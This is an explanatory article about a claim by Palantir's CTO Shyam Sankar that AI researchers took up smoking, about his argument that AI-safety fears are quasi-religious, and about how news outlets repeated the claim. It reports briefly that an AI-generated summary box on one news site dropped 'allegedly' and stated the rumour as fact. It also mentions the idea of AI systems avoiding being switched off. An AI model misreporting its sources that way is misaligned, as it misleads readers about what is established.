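# Shyam Sankar's October 2026 claim that AI researchers have taken up smoking because AI will cure cancer

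## What did Shyam Sankar say, and who is he?

Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir Technologies, an American company that sells data-analysis and artificial intelligence (AI) software to governments, armed forces and businesses. On 11 October 2026 CBS News published his interview with Margaret Brennan, the moderator of its Sunday politics programme "Face the Nation". He told her that many AI researchers had started smoking to show one another how much they believe in AI, which they expect to cure cancer. He described this as part of a "mass psychosis" and gave no evidence for the claim. The passage is under 200 words long, including Brennan's interruption, and comes in the middle of his argument about whether the public should believe people who warn that AI could be dangerous.

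### Sankar and Palantir

Sankar joined Palantir in 2006, with a degree in electrical and computer engineering from Cornell and a master's in management science and engineering from Stanford, according to *Shyam Sankar*, a profile on the interview archive CEOInterviews.AI. He was employee number 13, according to *Shyam Sankar*, a biography from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank where he used to be a trustee. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks corporate influence in government and is critical of him, says he has been chief technology officer since 2023.

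The Hudson Institute credits him with devising the job of "forward deployed engineer", a programmer who works alongside the customer and builds software around the customer's problem. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder who has interviewed him about the company's early years, also credits him with the name. His expertise, then, is in getting software to work inside large organisations rather than in the research that produces new AI models. He speaks about AI researchers' private habits as someone in a related field at best.

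Outside the company, the US Army Reserve commissioned him as a lieutenant colonel in 2025 in Detachment 201, a unit whose members include Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. In *Inside Palantir* (Torenberg, 2026), he discusses his film production company and his book *Mobilize*, which is about rebuilding American industry to prevent a world war. He was an experienced media guest by October, and in September he had called the push to slow AI development "cult-like" on Fox News.

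Peter Thiel and others founded Palantir after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and named it after the seeing-stones in *The Lord of the Rings*. Its clients include the Pentagon, the Israeli military and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to the introduction to *What Palantir Sees* (2025), a New York Times interview with Sankar. Its two main platforms are Gotham, for government agencies, and Foundry, for commercial customers. Both organise a client's data into a model of whatever the client deals with. The Revolving Door Project points out that for a government agency, this can mean mapping everything the agency knows about a person. A newer product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, connects AI systems to customers' existing data.

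Sankar told Brennan that planning a thousand military strikes would once have taken 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. Government work is a large part of Palantir's business. The company's revenue from the US government was nearly $2 billion in 2025, much of it from the Department of Defense, according to *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash* (Yildirim, 2026). Critics accuse Palantir of powering mass surveillance, which the company denies.

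### AGI, AI safety, doomers and effective altruists

Sankar's remarks and the reactions to them use several terms from the dispute over AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can think and reason at least as well as a person across most tasks, and the leading AI companies are racing to build it. AI safety is work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, including humans losing control of them. An AI doomer, a term used mostly by critics, is someone who thinks advanced AI may well bring catastrophe. Effective altruism (EA) is a roughly fifteen-year-old movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can. Many of them work on the risks from AI.

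These groups overlap and are easy to confuse. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir's CTO claims AI researchers are smoking*, reports that many effective altruists have gone to work at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, often on safety, but that not every effective altruist is involved with AI and not every safety researcher identifies with the movement. Sankar distinguished less sharply between the groups. In the same interview, he called effective altruism a doomsday cult and said the great majority of American AI researchers were under its influence.

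### The interview and the broadcast

CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) carries the full interview and notes that only "a portion" of it aired on the programme. CBS posted that page at 10:31 a.m. Eastern, and the programme starts at 10:30, according to CBS News' *"Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan" guests for Oct. 11, 2026* (2026), so Brennan and Sankar had probably recorded the conversation beforehand. CBS also released two videos, one of the full interview and one of the second half of the programme, which also featured Senator John Barrasso and Representative Chris Pappas.

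It is less clear whether the smoking passage aired, because the headnote does not identify which portion of the interview was broadcast. CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Oct. 11, 2026* (2026) lists Sankar among its five guests, which confirms that he was on the programme but not which of his answers were. A clip of the passage was on X the same day, but it could have come from either video. The CEOInterviews.AI profile summarises his "Face the Nation" appearance in some detail, including the figures for planning strikes, and does not mention smoking. That omission is weak evidence, since the site produces its summaries with AI assistance and may have passed over an odd aside. It is therefore safer to say that Sankar made the remark in an interview for "Face the Nation" than that he made it on television.

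In the same interview, Sankar also told Brennan that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI. Stan (2026) reported that claim in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*.

### The exchange in order

Two written versions of the smoking passage circulated. *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking* (Gruber, 2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, copies the passage from CBS's transcript. *Smoking Becomes Trendy In Silicon Valley* (Maxwell, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site SFist, uses the wording that the X account Fireside Alpha posted with its clip. The X version starts one sentence earlier than Gruber's and ends one clause earlier.

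Sankar said that once people understand that "it's actually a theological critique", they can weigh it against the empirical facts of what is happening. By "it" he evidently meant AI safety advocates' warnings about AI, which he wanted his audience to hear as statements of faith.

He then cited Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician and religious writer, for the idea that everyone has a "God-shaped hole" in the heart, a need that only God can fill. Pascal did write in the *Pensées* of an infinite abyss in human beings that God alone can fill, but the phrase about a hole is a later paraphrase, and Quiroz-Gutierrez calls the idea "often attributed" to him. Sankar said there was a profound truth in the saying, and complained that many of the people building AI in Silicon Valley had filled the hole with "the machine god of AGI".

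Sankar then gave smoking as an illustration, one of what he said were many interesting stories on the subject. He said that "so many AI researchers have started smoking" to signal to other researchers how much they believed in AI.

Sankar had not yet mentioned cancer, so nothing he had said connected smoking with confidence in AI. He had got as far as "I believe so much" when Brennan interrupted. "What? That makes no sense," she said, and began a question. Sankar continued, saying that AI is going to cure cancer and that a person who smokes is showing everyone that "my chips are all in". Brennan's objection was fair when she made it, and his answer at least explained what the gesture was supposed to mean.

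He ended by diagnosing a "mass psychosis, social delusion around it", which he thought was getting in the way of what is actually happening with AI. The X version leaves out the part about getting in the way, which helps to show what he was calling a psychosis. Readers have disagreed about that. Quiroz-Gutierrez applied the phrase to the mood in Silicon Valley as companies race towards AGI. Maxwell separately applied "social delusion" to the smoking and "mass psychosis" to the hope of curing cancer. The full sentence best fits Quiroz-Gutierrez's reading, in which the smoking is just one symptom of the delusion. A quasi-religious faith in AGI, if it is as common as Sankar thinks, could possibly obscure what is happening with AI, but some researchers smoking outside an office hardly could.

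Someone who reads only the X version could think Sankar was stating his own belief. In that version, Brennan asks, "What do you think?", and Sankar seems to answer, "I believe so much in AI that it's going to cure cancer." Two details in CBS's transcript, as Gruber copies it, count against that reading. Sankar had already said "I believe so much" before Brennan broke in, so he was resuming his own sentence, and her question ends in a dash because she never finished it. He was speaking as an imagined researcher who smokes. He continues in that voice in the next sentence, which in CBS's transcript begins with "So I will" before he breaks off for the line about chips. The X version leaves out this false start. Sankar also goes on to call the belief a delusion, which he would not do if he held it himself. Nowhere in the exchange did he give his own forecast of what AI will do about cancer.

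### What he asserted and what he left out

Read as a statement of fact, Sankar's line about smoking contains several claims, and some could be true while others are false. "So many" should mean more than a handful. The smokers are AI researchers, a narrower group than start-up founders, investors or technology workers in general. They must also have *started* smoking, so a researcher who has smoked since university, or who brought the habit from a country where it is more common, doesn't count.

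In Sankar's account, the researchers smoke to send their colleagues a message about AI. This motive is the most striking part of the story and the hardest for an outsider to know. Anyone can count the people smoking outside a laboratory, but to learn why they smoke, someone would have to ask or overhear them, and then decide whether a line about AI curing cancer was a reason or a joke.

Sankar gave no details that would let a listener check his claim. He did not name any researchers or companies, which Gruber regretted, guessing that the smokers must work at Anthropic. Sankar also did not say when or where the researchers took up smoking, or even roughly how many did. Maxwell, describing Sankar's comments on effective altruism, puts the number of AI researchers in the United States at roughly 2,000, so "so many" could mean twenty of them or five hundred.

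Sankar also did not say how he knew. Quiroz-Gutierrez and Maxwell both remarked on the lack of evidence, while Brennan objected during the exchange that the story made no sense, rather than that it was untrue. Sankar might have watched researchers smoking at a conference, heard about it over dinner, read about it or repeated a joke, and these sources would deserve very different amounts of weight. He introduced it as one of many "interesting stories", which suggests he had heard it rather than seen it, but this is a guess based on his wording.

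## Why did he raise smoking in an argument about AI safety?

Sankar told the smoking story as an example of religious behaviour. He saw faith behind warnings about AI, and a researcher who risks lung cancer expecting a future machine to cure it would be a vivid example of that faith. He had been making this argument for about a year before he mentioned smokers on CBS, and readers can judge most of it without the smoking story.

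### The case that AI safety is a religion

Sankar singled out a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and has put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10%. Stan reported that Sankar called this a theological critique rather than a scientific one. He had a point about the number, which is one person's judgement rather than a scientific result, because there is no record of past civilisations from which to calculate how often AI destroys them.

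He blamed effective altruism for much of the fear, and called the movement a "millenarian doomsday cult meets messianic complex". Millenarians expect an event, usually soon, that will transform the whole world. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as saying that these people had been thinking about AI doomsday scenarios since the early 2000s, "almost like a religion". Effective altruism did not exist then, so he presumably meant the older circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI whose blog LessWrong influenced the movement. His observation still has some force, because people who feared AI twenty years ago cannot have been first convinced by the AI systems of 2026.

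Sankar made the case more carefully at the end of October, in an interview with Ben Thompson's technology newsletter, Stratechery (2026), whose title mentioned an "AI Religious War". He had sent Thompson a list of topics beforehand, including whether effective altruism had turned AI safety into a secular religion. "Clearly I think so," he answered. *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he does not mind what anyone believes, but objects when people present their beliefs to the public as technical critiques. He also said that to talk of either utopia or extinction is to reject human agency and the duty to engineer AI systems carefully. This version of his argument can be right even if no researcher is deluded, because he is asking researchers to separate what they have measured from what they expect, which is reasonable to ask of any scientist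 who addresses the public.

He does support some kinds of safety. The CEOInterviews.AI profile, *Shyam Sankar*, quotes him as telling the technology industry that "designing safe products is your job", and that it must also show Americans real benefits, such as job growth, rather than help with booking travel. On CBS he said the priorities should be economic growth, national security and safe engineering. According to Maxwell, he would leave existing government agencies to regulate how people use AI in fields such as medicine and defence.

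A medical regulator can decide whether an AI system reads scans accurately enough to use on patients. But it has no obvious authority over a company training a far more powerful system, and the people Sankar is criticising worry about what such a system might do before any hospital buys it. His policy would be enough only if that worry were unfounded, so his case for it depends on his claim that the worry is theology.

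### The Douthat interview

Sankar had made much of this argument in *What Palantir Sees*, an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat released on 30 October 2025 as an episode of Douthat's podcast "Interesting Times". Douthat raised the view that AI could become superintelligent and give a country as great a military advantage as the atomic bomb did. Sankar said he was "super skeptical". He said "secularists in Silicon Valley" were using AGI to fill the God-shaped hole, and had no empirical basis for expecting steadily improving models to reach a "cliff" and turn people into house cats. He said religious people were the most sceptical of this, while transhumanists, who hope to use technology to go beyond human limits, wished it were true. He did not mention smoking or effective altruism in that answer.

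He did offer some evidence from workplaces he visits for his job. He described an intensive-care nurse in Tampa who now spends less time on clinical notes and more at the bedside, and a maker of submarine parts in New Hampshire who spends less time replanning work. He said workers like these were "wildly positive" about their children's future. This is decent evidence that AI helps some people now, although a worker might hesitate to complain about it to a visiting technology executive. But Coxon fears extinction from systems much more capable than the ones that write up a nurse's notes, and the nurse's experience with today's software doesn't show how those systems would behave.

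Sankar also called Silicon Valley's doomerism "a fund-raising shtick". He said the leading AI companies tell investors that their technology is powerful enough to cause mass unemployment, so anyone who doesn't invest will end up poor. This fits awkwardly with the charge of religion, because calling something a shtick implies that it's insincere. But people can make money from a belief they sincerely hold, and Sankar connected the two charges by saying that the companies live in a bubble that happens to be good for raising money.

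The fundraising theory explains predictions about jobs better than predictions about extinction. An investor might pay to own AI that could replace office workers, but has less reason to want AI that could kill him or that a frightened government could ban. Coxon anticipated the charge in his resignation post, writing "This is not a marketing stunt", as PBS News Hour reported. He also left two months before his equity in Anthropic vested, according to press accounts summarised in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026).

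Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who disagrees with the doomers, argues that Coxon was one of them long before he joined OpenAI and then Anthropic, and that an organised network of effective altruists helped him publicise his exit. But Goertzel still thinks Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. If Goertzel is right, the episode supports Sankar's view that ideology came first and counts against his other view, that the fear is a sales pitch.

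### What Pascal wrote

The passage behind the "God-shaped hole" is in the *Pensées*, the notes for a defence of Christianity that Pascal left unfinished when he died in 1662. Pascal writes that everyone seeks happiness, even people who hang themselves, but that nobody has ever reached it without faith. He concludes that human beings once had true happiness and lost it, and that only an empty trace remains. People try to fill the emptiness with whatever is around them, he says, but fail because only something infinite and unchanging can fill an infinite abyss. He lists things people have put in God's place, including stars, cabbages, leeks, insects, plague, war and adultery.

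AGI could easily join that list, so Sankar's use of Pascal is fair up to a point. But Sankar says that people in Silicon Valley have *filled* the hole with AGI, while Pascal thought that nothing finite could fill it and took the failure as a sign of what was missing. Pascal's account is also less convenient for Sankar than the popular phrase, because it covers anyone who looks for ultimate satisfaction in a finite thing. Nations and industries are also finite, so a reader who accepts Pascal's account could question Sankar's hopes for American industry in the same way that Sankar questions hopes for AGI.

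The list also includes plague and war. People may have made gods of them, but both kill people. Even if some researchers do worship AGI, that isn't evidence of whether it is dangerous.

### Does explaining a belief show that it is false?

The "genetic fallacy" is the mistake of rejecting a belief because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its tail. Chemists accept the structure because of the experiments that followed, regardless of how Kekulé thought of it. Similarly, someone who came to fear AI because they had lost their religion could still be right about AI.

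An explanation like Sankar's can still reduce the weight of testimony. If a person would have believed in a coming catastrophe whatever the evidence, their belief is not evidence for it. A thousand researchers who caught a belief from one another also provide much weaker evidence than a thousand who reached it separately. This is the best use of his argument, and if he could show that the belief spread this way, people would have good reason to be less impressed by open letters and surveys. He would still have to answer the researchers' reasons, for example by showing that people will be able to correct AI systems however capable those systems become.

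Sceptics have psychological motives too. Douthat told Sankar that he is religious and worries about being "overly tempted" to give too little weight to the more dramatic AGI scenarios. Sankar remarked that religious people are the most sceptical, which could be because unbelievers want a machine god or because believers don't want one to exist.

Writers have also applied this kind of explanation to Palantir. An essay on the site Wisdom of Crowds attributes chief executive Alex Karp's wish to defend the West to "a deep feeling of vulnerability" that he has had since growing up with a Jewish father and a Black mother. That may well be true, but it does not settle whether the West needs defending.

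### Hope and fear

Sankar was using the smoking story against pessimists, whose fear of AI is the subject of the cult charge. On its own, though, the story would be evidence that some researchers are too optimistic. A researcher who smokes because AI will cure cancer expects to be alive in thirty years to need the cure, and so doesn't expect AI to kill everybody by 2030.

The two fit together if hopeful and fearful researchers both believe AI will soon be powerful enough to remake the world, and disagree only about whether the result will be good for people. Johnson (2026), in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, a newsletter article from eight days before the CBS interview, describes such a movement. He says the rationalists, the community around LessWrong, are awaiting a "Machine God", and include both optimists who want to speed AI up and others who think it will end the world. Sankar's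 own phrase covers both views, since it refers to a doomsday cult and a messianic complex. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, make a related complaint from a different political direction. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, they object that people who hail AI as a saviour and people who call it an existential threat have too much influence on the debate.

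One person can also hold both views without contradiction, just as a surgeon can recommend an operation that will probably succeed but might kill the patient. Many AI researchers do hold both. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction. Their uncertainty is hard to reconcile with taking up smoking in the belief that AI will cure cancer.

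Even if the smoking story is true, it is a weak reason to ignore the warnings. Researchers so sure of AI that they had stopped worrying about lung cancer would be overconfident about what they were building, and that would be a reason to have someone else check their work.

### Do most AI researchers share effective altruism's outlook?

Sankar gave no source for saying that "the vast majority" of American AI researchers share the movement's worldview, and it is unclear whom he counted in his total of roughly 2,000. Grace's team received 2,778 responses from around the world, from only a minority of the people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. A total of 2,000 for the United States must therefore refer to a narrower group, perhaps the research staff of the leading companies.

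Serious worry is common. Between 38% and 51% of Grace's respondents, depending on how she and her colleagues worded the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Coxon's figure is therefore well within the ordinary range for the field, though these respondents are not a vast majority. Sankar's supporters could fairly object that the survey is three years old, that people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer it, and that AI Impacts has taken money from donors in the effective altruism movement. But the last two points suggest that the true share in 2023 was lower, which would not help him.

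Worrying about AI risk is also different from being an effective altruist. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. This idea is common in the AI safety writing that effective altruists read. The sample is small, but most of these experts seem to have become concerned without learning about it.

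The best evidence for Sankar may be a statement from July 2026. Pirate Wires (2026), a publication hostile to the movement, reports that over 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it and describes it as a plea to the White House to slow their companies down. Many employees of AI companies are not researchers, so the signatures don't show that a majority of the 2,000 researchers supported the plea. A person can also want AI development to slow down without accepting effective altruism's views on charity, animals or the distant future.

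The movement's followers are hard to count because it has no agreed boundary. According to an essay in the magazine Compact, also hostile, many effective altruists dropped the name after the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had championed the movement, but the ideas endured. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was by many accounts a key figure in the movement's early days and now denies any link to it. Because Sankar spoke of a worldview rather than membership, such denials don't refute him, but he can also count almost anyone who worries about AI.

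Effective altruists reply that he has mistaken a part of the movement for the whole. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes that many members, even some who work on AI safety, do not think AI will kill everyone. A former diplomat, she joined because of the movement's approach to charity. She cites an estimate by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that this work has saved about 340,000 lives, mostly those of young children in poor countries, by funding things such as bed nets, malaria medicine and vitamin A. Her reply is a good answer to "doomsday cult" as a description of the whole movement, but a weaker one when the description is applied to AI researchers, who could belong disproportionately to what she calls its loudest minority.

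Some other critics of the movement, who are not allies of Palantir, also call it a cult. The philosopher Émile P. Torres calls it "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). Sankar sees effective altruists as the main force holding AI back, but Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes almost the opposite complaint, that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Both complaints can hardly be true unless effective altruists disagree among themselves much more than members of a cult usually do.

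### The dispute over slowing AI

By October the argument about effective altruism had become political. PBS News Hour counted more than 70 million views of Coxon's 8 September resignation post within a day. The following week, President Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax", and Sankar called the ideology behind them an "attempted coup", according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'Attempted Coup'*. On 16 September an X account linked to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist. The caption was "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country", according to Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*.

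The line of attack was older than the crisis. In November 2025, less than two weeks after the Douthat interview, Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that effective altruist billionaires were funding with $1 billion. Compact puts the 2025 spending of six grantmakers aligned with the movement at $1.25 billion, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, also aligned with it, has lobbied for AI regulation. Anyone can examine that lobbying, as they can Palantir's, and it is much more ordinary than a cult or a coup.

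When Sankar spoke to Brennan, he was taking a side in a fight over whether the government should slow AI down. He sided with the administration, which buys his company's software. He also had his own reasons to want speed. He told Fox Business, in *America needs AI manufacturing speed to prevent global conflict and outpace adversaries*, that AI was a "historic opportunity" to secure the country's next decade of prosperity. He had told Douthat that China worried him because its leaders did not share Silicon Valley's AGI fantasies and were concentrating on putting AI to economic use. If he is right about China, and mistaken warnings slow America down, the consequences could be serious.

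### Palantir's stake

Palantir relies on other companies' AI models, so it gains when the models improve and customers feel able to use them. "I want the models to get more powerful," Sankar told Douthat. He compared AI to electricity, which became valuable once people built machine tools that ran on it. In this comparison, the AI companies are the power stations and Palantir makes the tools. This is a sensible view of how technologies spread, but it is also the view that gives Palantir the most important role.

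Palantir also had a stake in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", and Amodei said he could not in good conscience agree. The government threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and made a deal with OpenAI. According to Gioino's *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026), Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform depended on models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus, and losing Claude would have forced Palantir to rebuild the platform around other models in the middle of its contracts. Karp warned at the time that AI companies that took away white-collar jobs and also let down the military would be taken over by the government. Sankar told reporters that month that working with the Pentagon was in the "national interest", according to Semafor's *Palantir CTO says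 US has ‘lost deterrence’* (2026).

The Pentagon later labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stopped using its products, including Claude, which had been part of the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Sankar told Brennan that Claude had been replaced without affecting operations. Stan reports that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Sankar also said that the freedom to switch between models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. A smooth replacement therefore benefited the Pentagon and helped Palantir promote its product.

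Mocking AI researchers on CBS could also have annoyed people whose models Palantir still needs. Two and a half weeks later, he told Thompson, "We still work with Anthropic," adding that Palantir had been "stuck in the middle" of the dispute and that he did not regret the relationship. His willingness to risk annoying them is some evidence that he meant what he said.

Douthat had suggested to Sankar that it was in his interest to convince himself that the moral stakes would stay limited, since Palantir must keep deciding who should have a powerful technology. Sankar granted that someone could take the "facile view" that he had an incentive to believe this, but replied that he spends every day building things that inform his position.

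That is a fair reply. Rejecting Sankar's argument because Palantir profits from it would repeat his own mistake about the doomers, since people with a stake are often right and sometimes know the most. A stake is a reason to look for support that doesn't depend on the speaker. Much of Sankar's case can be checked this way, since anyone can ask how Coxon arrived at 10% or whether existing agencies could oversee the training of a powerful model, but he offered only his word that AI researchers have taken up smoking.

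## How did journalists and commentators react?

Within five days, journalists had carried Sankar's story from an American political programme to newspapers in Malaysia and Norway, with only his word to go on. Hardly any of them said outright that they believed it. Some doubted it, many enjoyed it as a joke, and several pointed out that he had given no evidence. The claim still seemed better supported as it spread, because writers copied it from one another and often left out that it came from one man in one interview.

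### How the story spread

The X account Fireside Alpha posted its clip on 11 October, the day CBS published the interview. In the caption, which Maxwell reproduced, it wrote that Palantir's chief technology officer "reveals AI researchers are taking up smoking". By using the word "reveals", the account presented the story as true before any journalist had looked at it.

Pearl (2026) wrote about the clip for the technology site Gizmodo the next afternoon, in *Based AI People Are Supposedly Smoking Because AI Will Cure Cancer*. ("Based" is internet slang for someone who doesn't care what others think.) Three hours later, the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español published a short item in Spanish, *Alto cargo de Palantir revela la inesperada razón* (2026).

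Coverage peaked on Tuesday 13 October. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote about the remark for Fortune and Maxwell for SFist, and other articles came out in the United States, Britain, Germany and Hungary. The German article, WinFuture's *Palantir-CTO* (2026), linked to a Business Insider report, so Business Insider had covered the remark by that morning.

On Wednesday the story reached Malaysia, in Utusan Malaysia's *Penyelidik merokok selepas yakin AI mampu sembuhkan kanser* (2026), and China, in *疯狂！硅谷AI研究员抽烟证明信仰* (2026), which the technology news service Kuai Keji had uploaded to the portal ifeng (凤凰网). On Thursday the American radio host Kim Komando released a podcast episode called *AI researchers take up smoking*. Gruber posted on Friday 16 October, as did a Norwegian newspaper and a Greek technology site.

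This coverage adds very little evidence, because the writers were repeating what one person said in one interview. Those who said more about smoking in the technology industry mostly relied on a September Business Insider article about start-up founders.

### Who believed him?

Pearl was the most sceptical. His subheading read "Probably best not to treat this like a real trend", and he compared the remark to one from a 13-year-old whose uncle "works at Nintendo". But he didn't call it false. He allowed that Sankar might know researchers who smoke for this reason, or might have been thinking of the Business Insider article. That is a fair verdict, because Sankar gave no details but his claim could still be true.

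Rob Thubron was readier to believe it in TechSpot's *Some AI researchers are taking up smoking* (2026). He wrote that it "very well may be" true, given how some people fetishise AI, and that if so it was "very stupid and a bit sad". He gave medical reasons why the smokers would be wrong. He also suggested that they might be smoking because they feared AI would leave them no future to worry about, which would make them pessimists rather than the optimists Sankar described.

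Thubron's reason for half believing the story is circular. Sankar told it to show that researchers have a religious faith in AI, and Thubron found it plausible because some people have that faith. Kuai Keji reasoned the same way in an article on 凤凰网. It warned that nobody could yet verify the claim independently, then added that such behaviour was not unimaginable when some people had come to deify AI. Anyone who already thinks AI researchers are fanatics will easily accept the story, and may then count it as further proof.

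Quiroz-Gutierrez was the most careful to distinguish Sankar's claim from what was known. As well as noting the lack of evidence, he called the example "seemingly far-fetched" and said it was unclear how many researchers were smoking to show their confidence in AI. He also mentioned that Palantir, Sankar's company, stocks free nicotine pouches in vending machines at its Washington office. IBTimes UK's *Some AI Researchers Are Taking Up Smoking as a 'Flex'* (2026) included a warning about the evidence in its summary, and the French programmers' site Developpez.com pointed out in *Les chercheurs en IA se mettent à fumer* that Sankar had not named any researchers.

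Pearl, Thubron and Gruber quoted no AI researchers, which would have been a better test of the claim, and carried no comment from Anthropic or Palantir. The closest thing to testimony in their coverage came from people outside the laboratories. Several writers repeated a line about robots curing lung cancer that Avi Schiffmann, a start-up founder who smokes, had given Business Insider in September. Pearl also found an X user, Mohammed Fayaz Salim, who replied to the clip that it was true of him. Fayaz Salim said he had been "a lot more cavalier" since realising that almost any health condition would be solved in the 2030s. Pearl thought he sounded serious, but also thought he had smoked before he came to believe in AI. If so, he had only become less worried about a habit he already had, whereas Sankar's claim was that researchers had started smoking.

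By 1 November, when Constantin reported on Sankar's Stratechery interview, the smokers were no longer the news.

Some outlets left out the objection by Brennan, the interviewer, who interrupted Sankar to say that his anecdote made no sense. Pearl replaced the interruption with an ellipsis, and RT en Español joined Sankar's sentences before and after it into one quotation.

### The jokes

Pearl quoted another X user, whom he judged "probably-kidding-but-maybe-not", as writing, "Alright I'm going to start smoking now." In *AI Researchers Are Specifically Picking Up Crushing Cigs*, published on the men's site BroBible, Italiano (2026) wrote that some researchers appeared to be staking their health on what they said about AI. *Røyking er inn* (2026), a wry item in the Norwegian daily Klassekampen, described Silicon Valley's AI researchers putting away their running shoes and gathering at the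 smokers' corner. After reporting Sankar's diagnosis of mass psychosis, the writer added, "Said the man who works for Peter Thiel."

That joke and the one about Nintendo were among the few that made fun of Sankar. Most of the laughter was at the researchers, although nobody had found one who fitted his description.

Ben Collins, chief executive of the satirical newspaper The Onion, pointed out on Threads that his paper had published a similar joke in 2013, and Gruber passed this on to his readers. The Onion's article was about a man who drinks five Diet Cokes a day and hopes that doctors are working on a cure for whatever the soda does to him.

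The comparison with the man who drinks Diet Coke is a good one because he doesn't need to believe in an all-powerful AI. He likes the drink, would rather not think about the consequences, and relies on medicine to deal with them. If a few AI researchers smoke and say that AI will save them, they may be doing much the same thing. But the man is excusing a habit he already has, while the researchers Sankar describes start a harmful one to show their confidence. That behaviour is much stranger, so the claim needs better evidence.

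### Gruber's guess about Anthropic

Gruber's own comments were harsher. He wrote that if there was any truth in the story ("and good god do I hope there is"), the smokers had to be Anthropic researchers. He called them "the religious kooks" who believe they are creating an AI god and hold the "psychotic belief" that Claude is already conscious. He ended by inviting them, with an obscenity, to smoke if they had cigarettes.

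He presented the part about smoking as a guess, but had no evidence about who smokes. He went from Sankar's picture of researchers who worship AI to Anthropic, the company he considers most religious, though the passage he quoted from Sankar does not mention Anthropic.

Gruber was much less tentative about what Anthropic's researchers believe, and he went further than the company does. Business Standard reported in October that Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake. The article was about the company's new ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. The ban doesn't require a belief that Claude can suffer, though someone who shares Gruber's view might read it that way. A cook who isn't sure whether lobsters feel pain may still stun one before boiling it, as a precaution.

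Some people at Anthropic may well privately believe that Claude is conscious, whatever the company's stated position. To support his description, Gruber linked to a 29 September New York Times article about Anthropic and Claude's morals, but he didn't say how many of the researchers he thought it fitted. Even a researcher who was certain that Claude was conscious would have no special reason to smoke, because the reason Sankar gave was that AI will cure cancer, which is a separate question from whether AI has experiences.

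### How the claim changed in the retelling

Nine of sixteen articles, posts and podcast pages about the remark had headlines that neither mentioned Sankar nor expressed any doubt. The sixteen were in nine languages and are only part of what people published. TechSpot's headline stated that some researchers were taking up smoking, and Utusan Malaysia's that researchers smoke after becoming confident that AI can cure cancer. In Hungary, PCWPlus called the researchers "tech bros" in its headline, *Azért dohányoznak a techbrók, mert az AI úgyis megtalálja a rák gyógymódját*. Most of these writers named Sankar soon afterwards, but people who read only the headline would not have known that the story was one man's claim.

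Some pages were more cautious in one place than in another. Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline used "claims" for Sankar's statement, while the title in the page's code, which a browser tab or search engine may display, referred to "tech insiders" who were "reportedly" taking up smoking. At WinFuture, Witold Pryjda wrote that researchers were "allegedly" starting to smoke. A summary box above his article, which its label "AI overview" suggests was written by AI, left out "allegedly" and presented the rumour as fact.

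*Παράνοια στη Silicon Valley* (Amprazis, 2026), an article on the Greek site Techmaniacs, also included a picture, described as showing a Silicon Valley AI researcher smoking in front of a screen that reads "AI Cancer Cure". The picture is presumably an illustration, and no reporter had met a researcher like the one it shows.

Retellings often made the claim more modest. Sankar had said "so many" researchers, and RT en Español kept "many", but Quiroz-Gutierrez, Maxwell and IBTimes UK all wrote "some" when describing the claim in their own words, and Utusan Malaysia reduced it to a handful. Perhaps they were being careful, since "so many" was the hardest part to believe. But the smaller claim is much harder to disprove, because three smokers in San Francisco would make "some" true without amounting to a mass psychosis.

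Most of the headlines also changed the motive. Sankar said researchers smoke to show other researchers how much they believe in AI, but in the headlines they smoke because they believe AI will cure cancer, as if they had stopped worrying about the risk.

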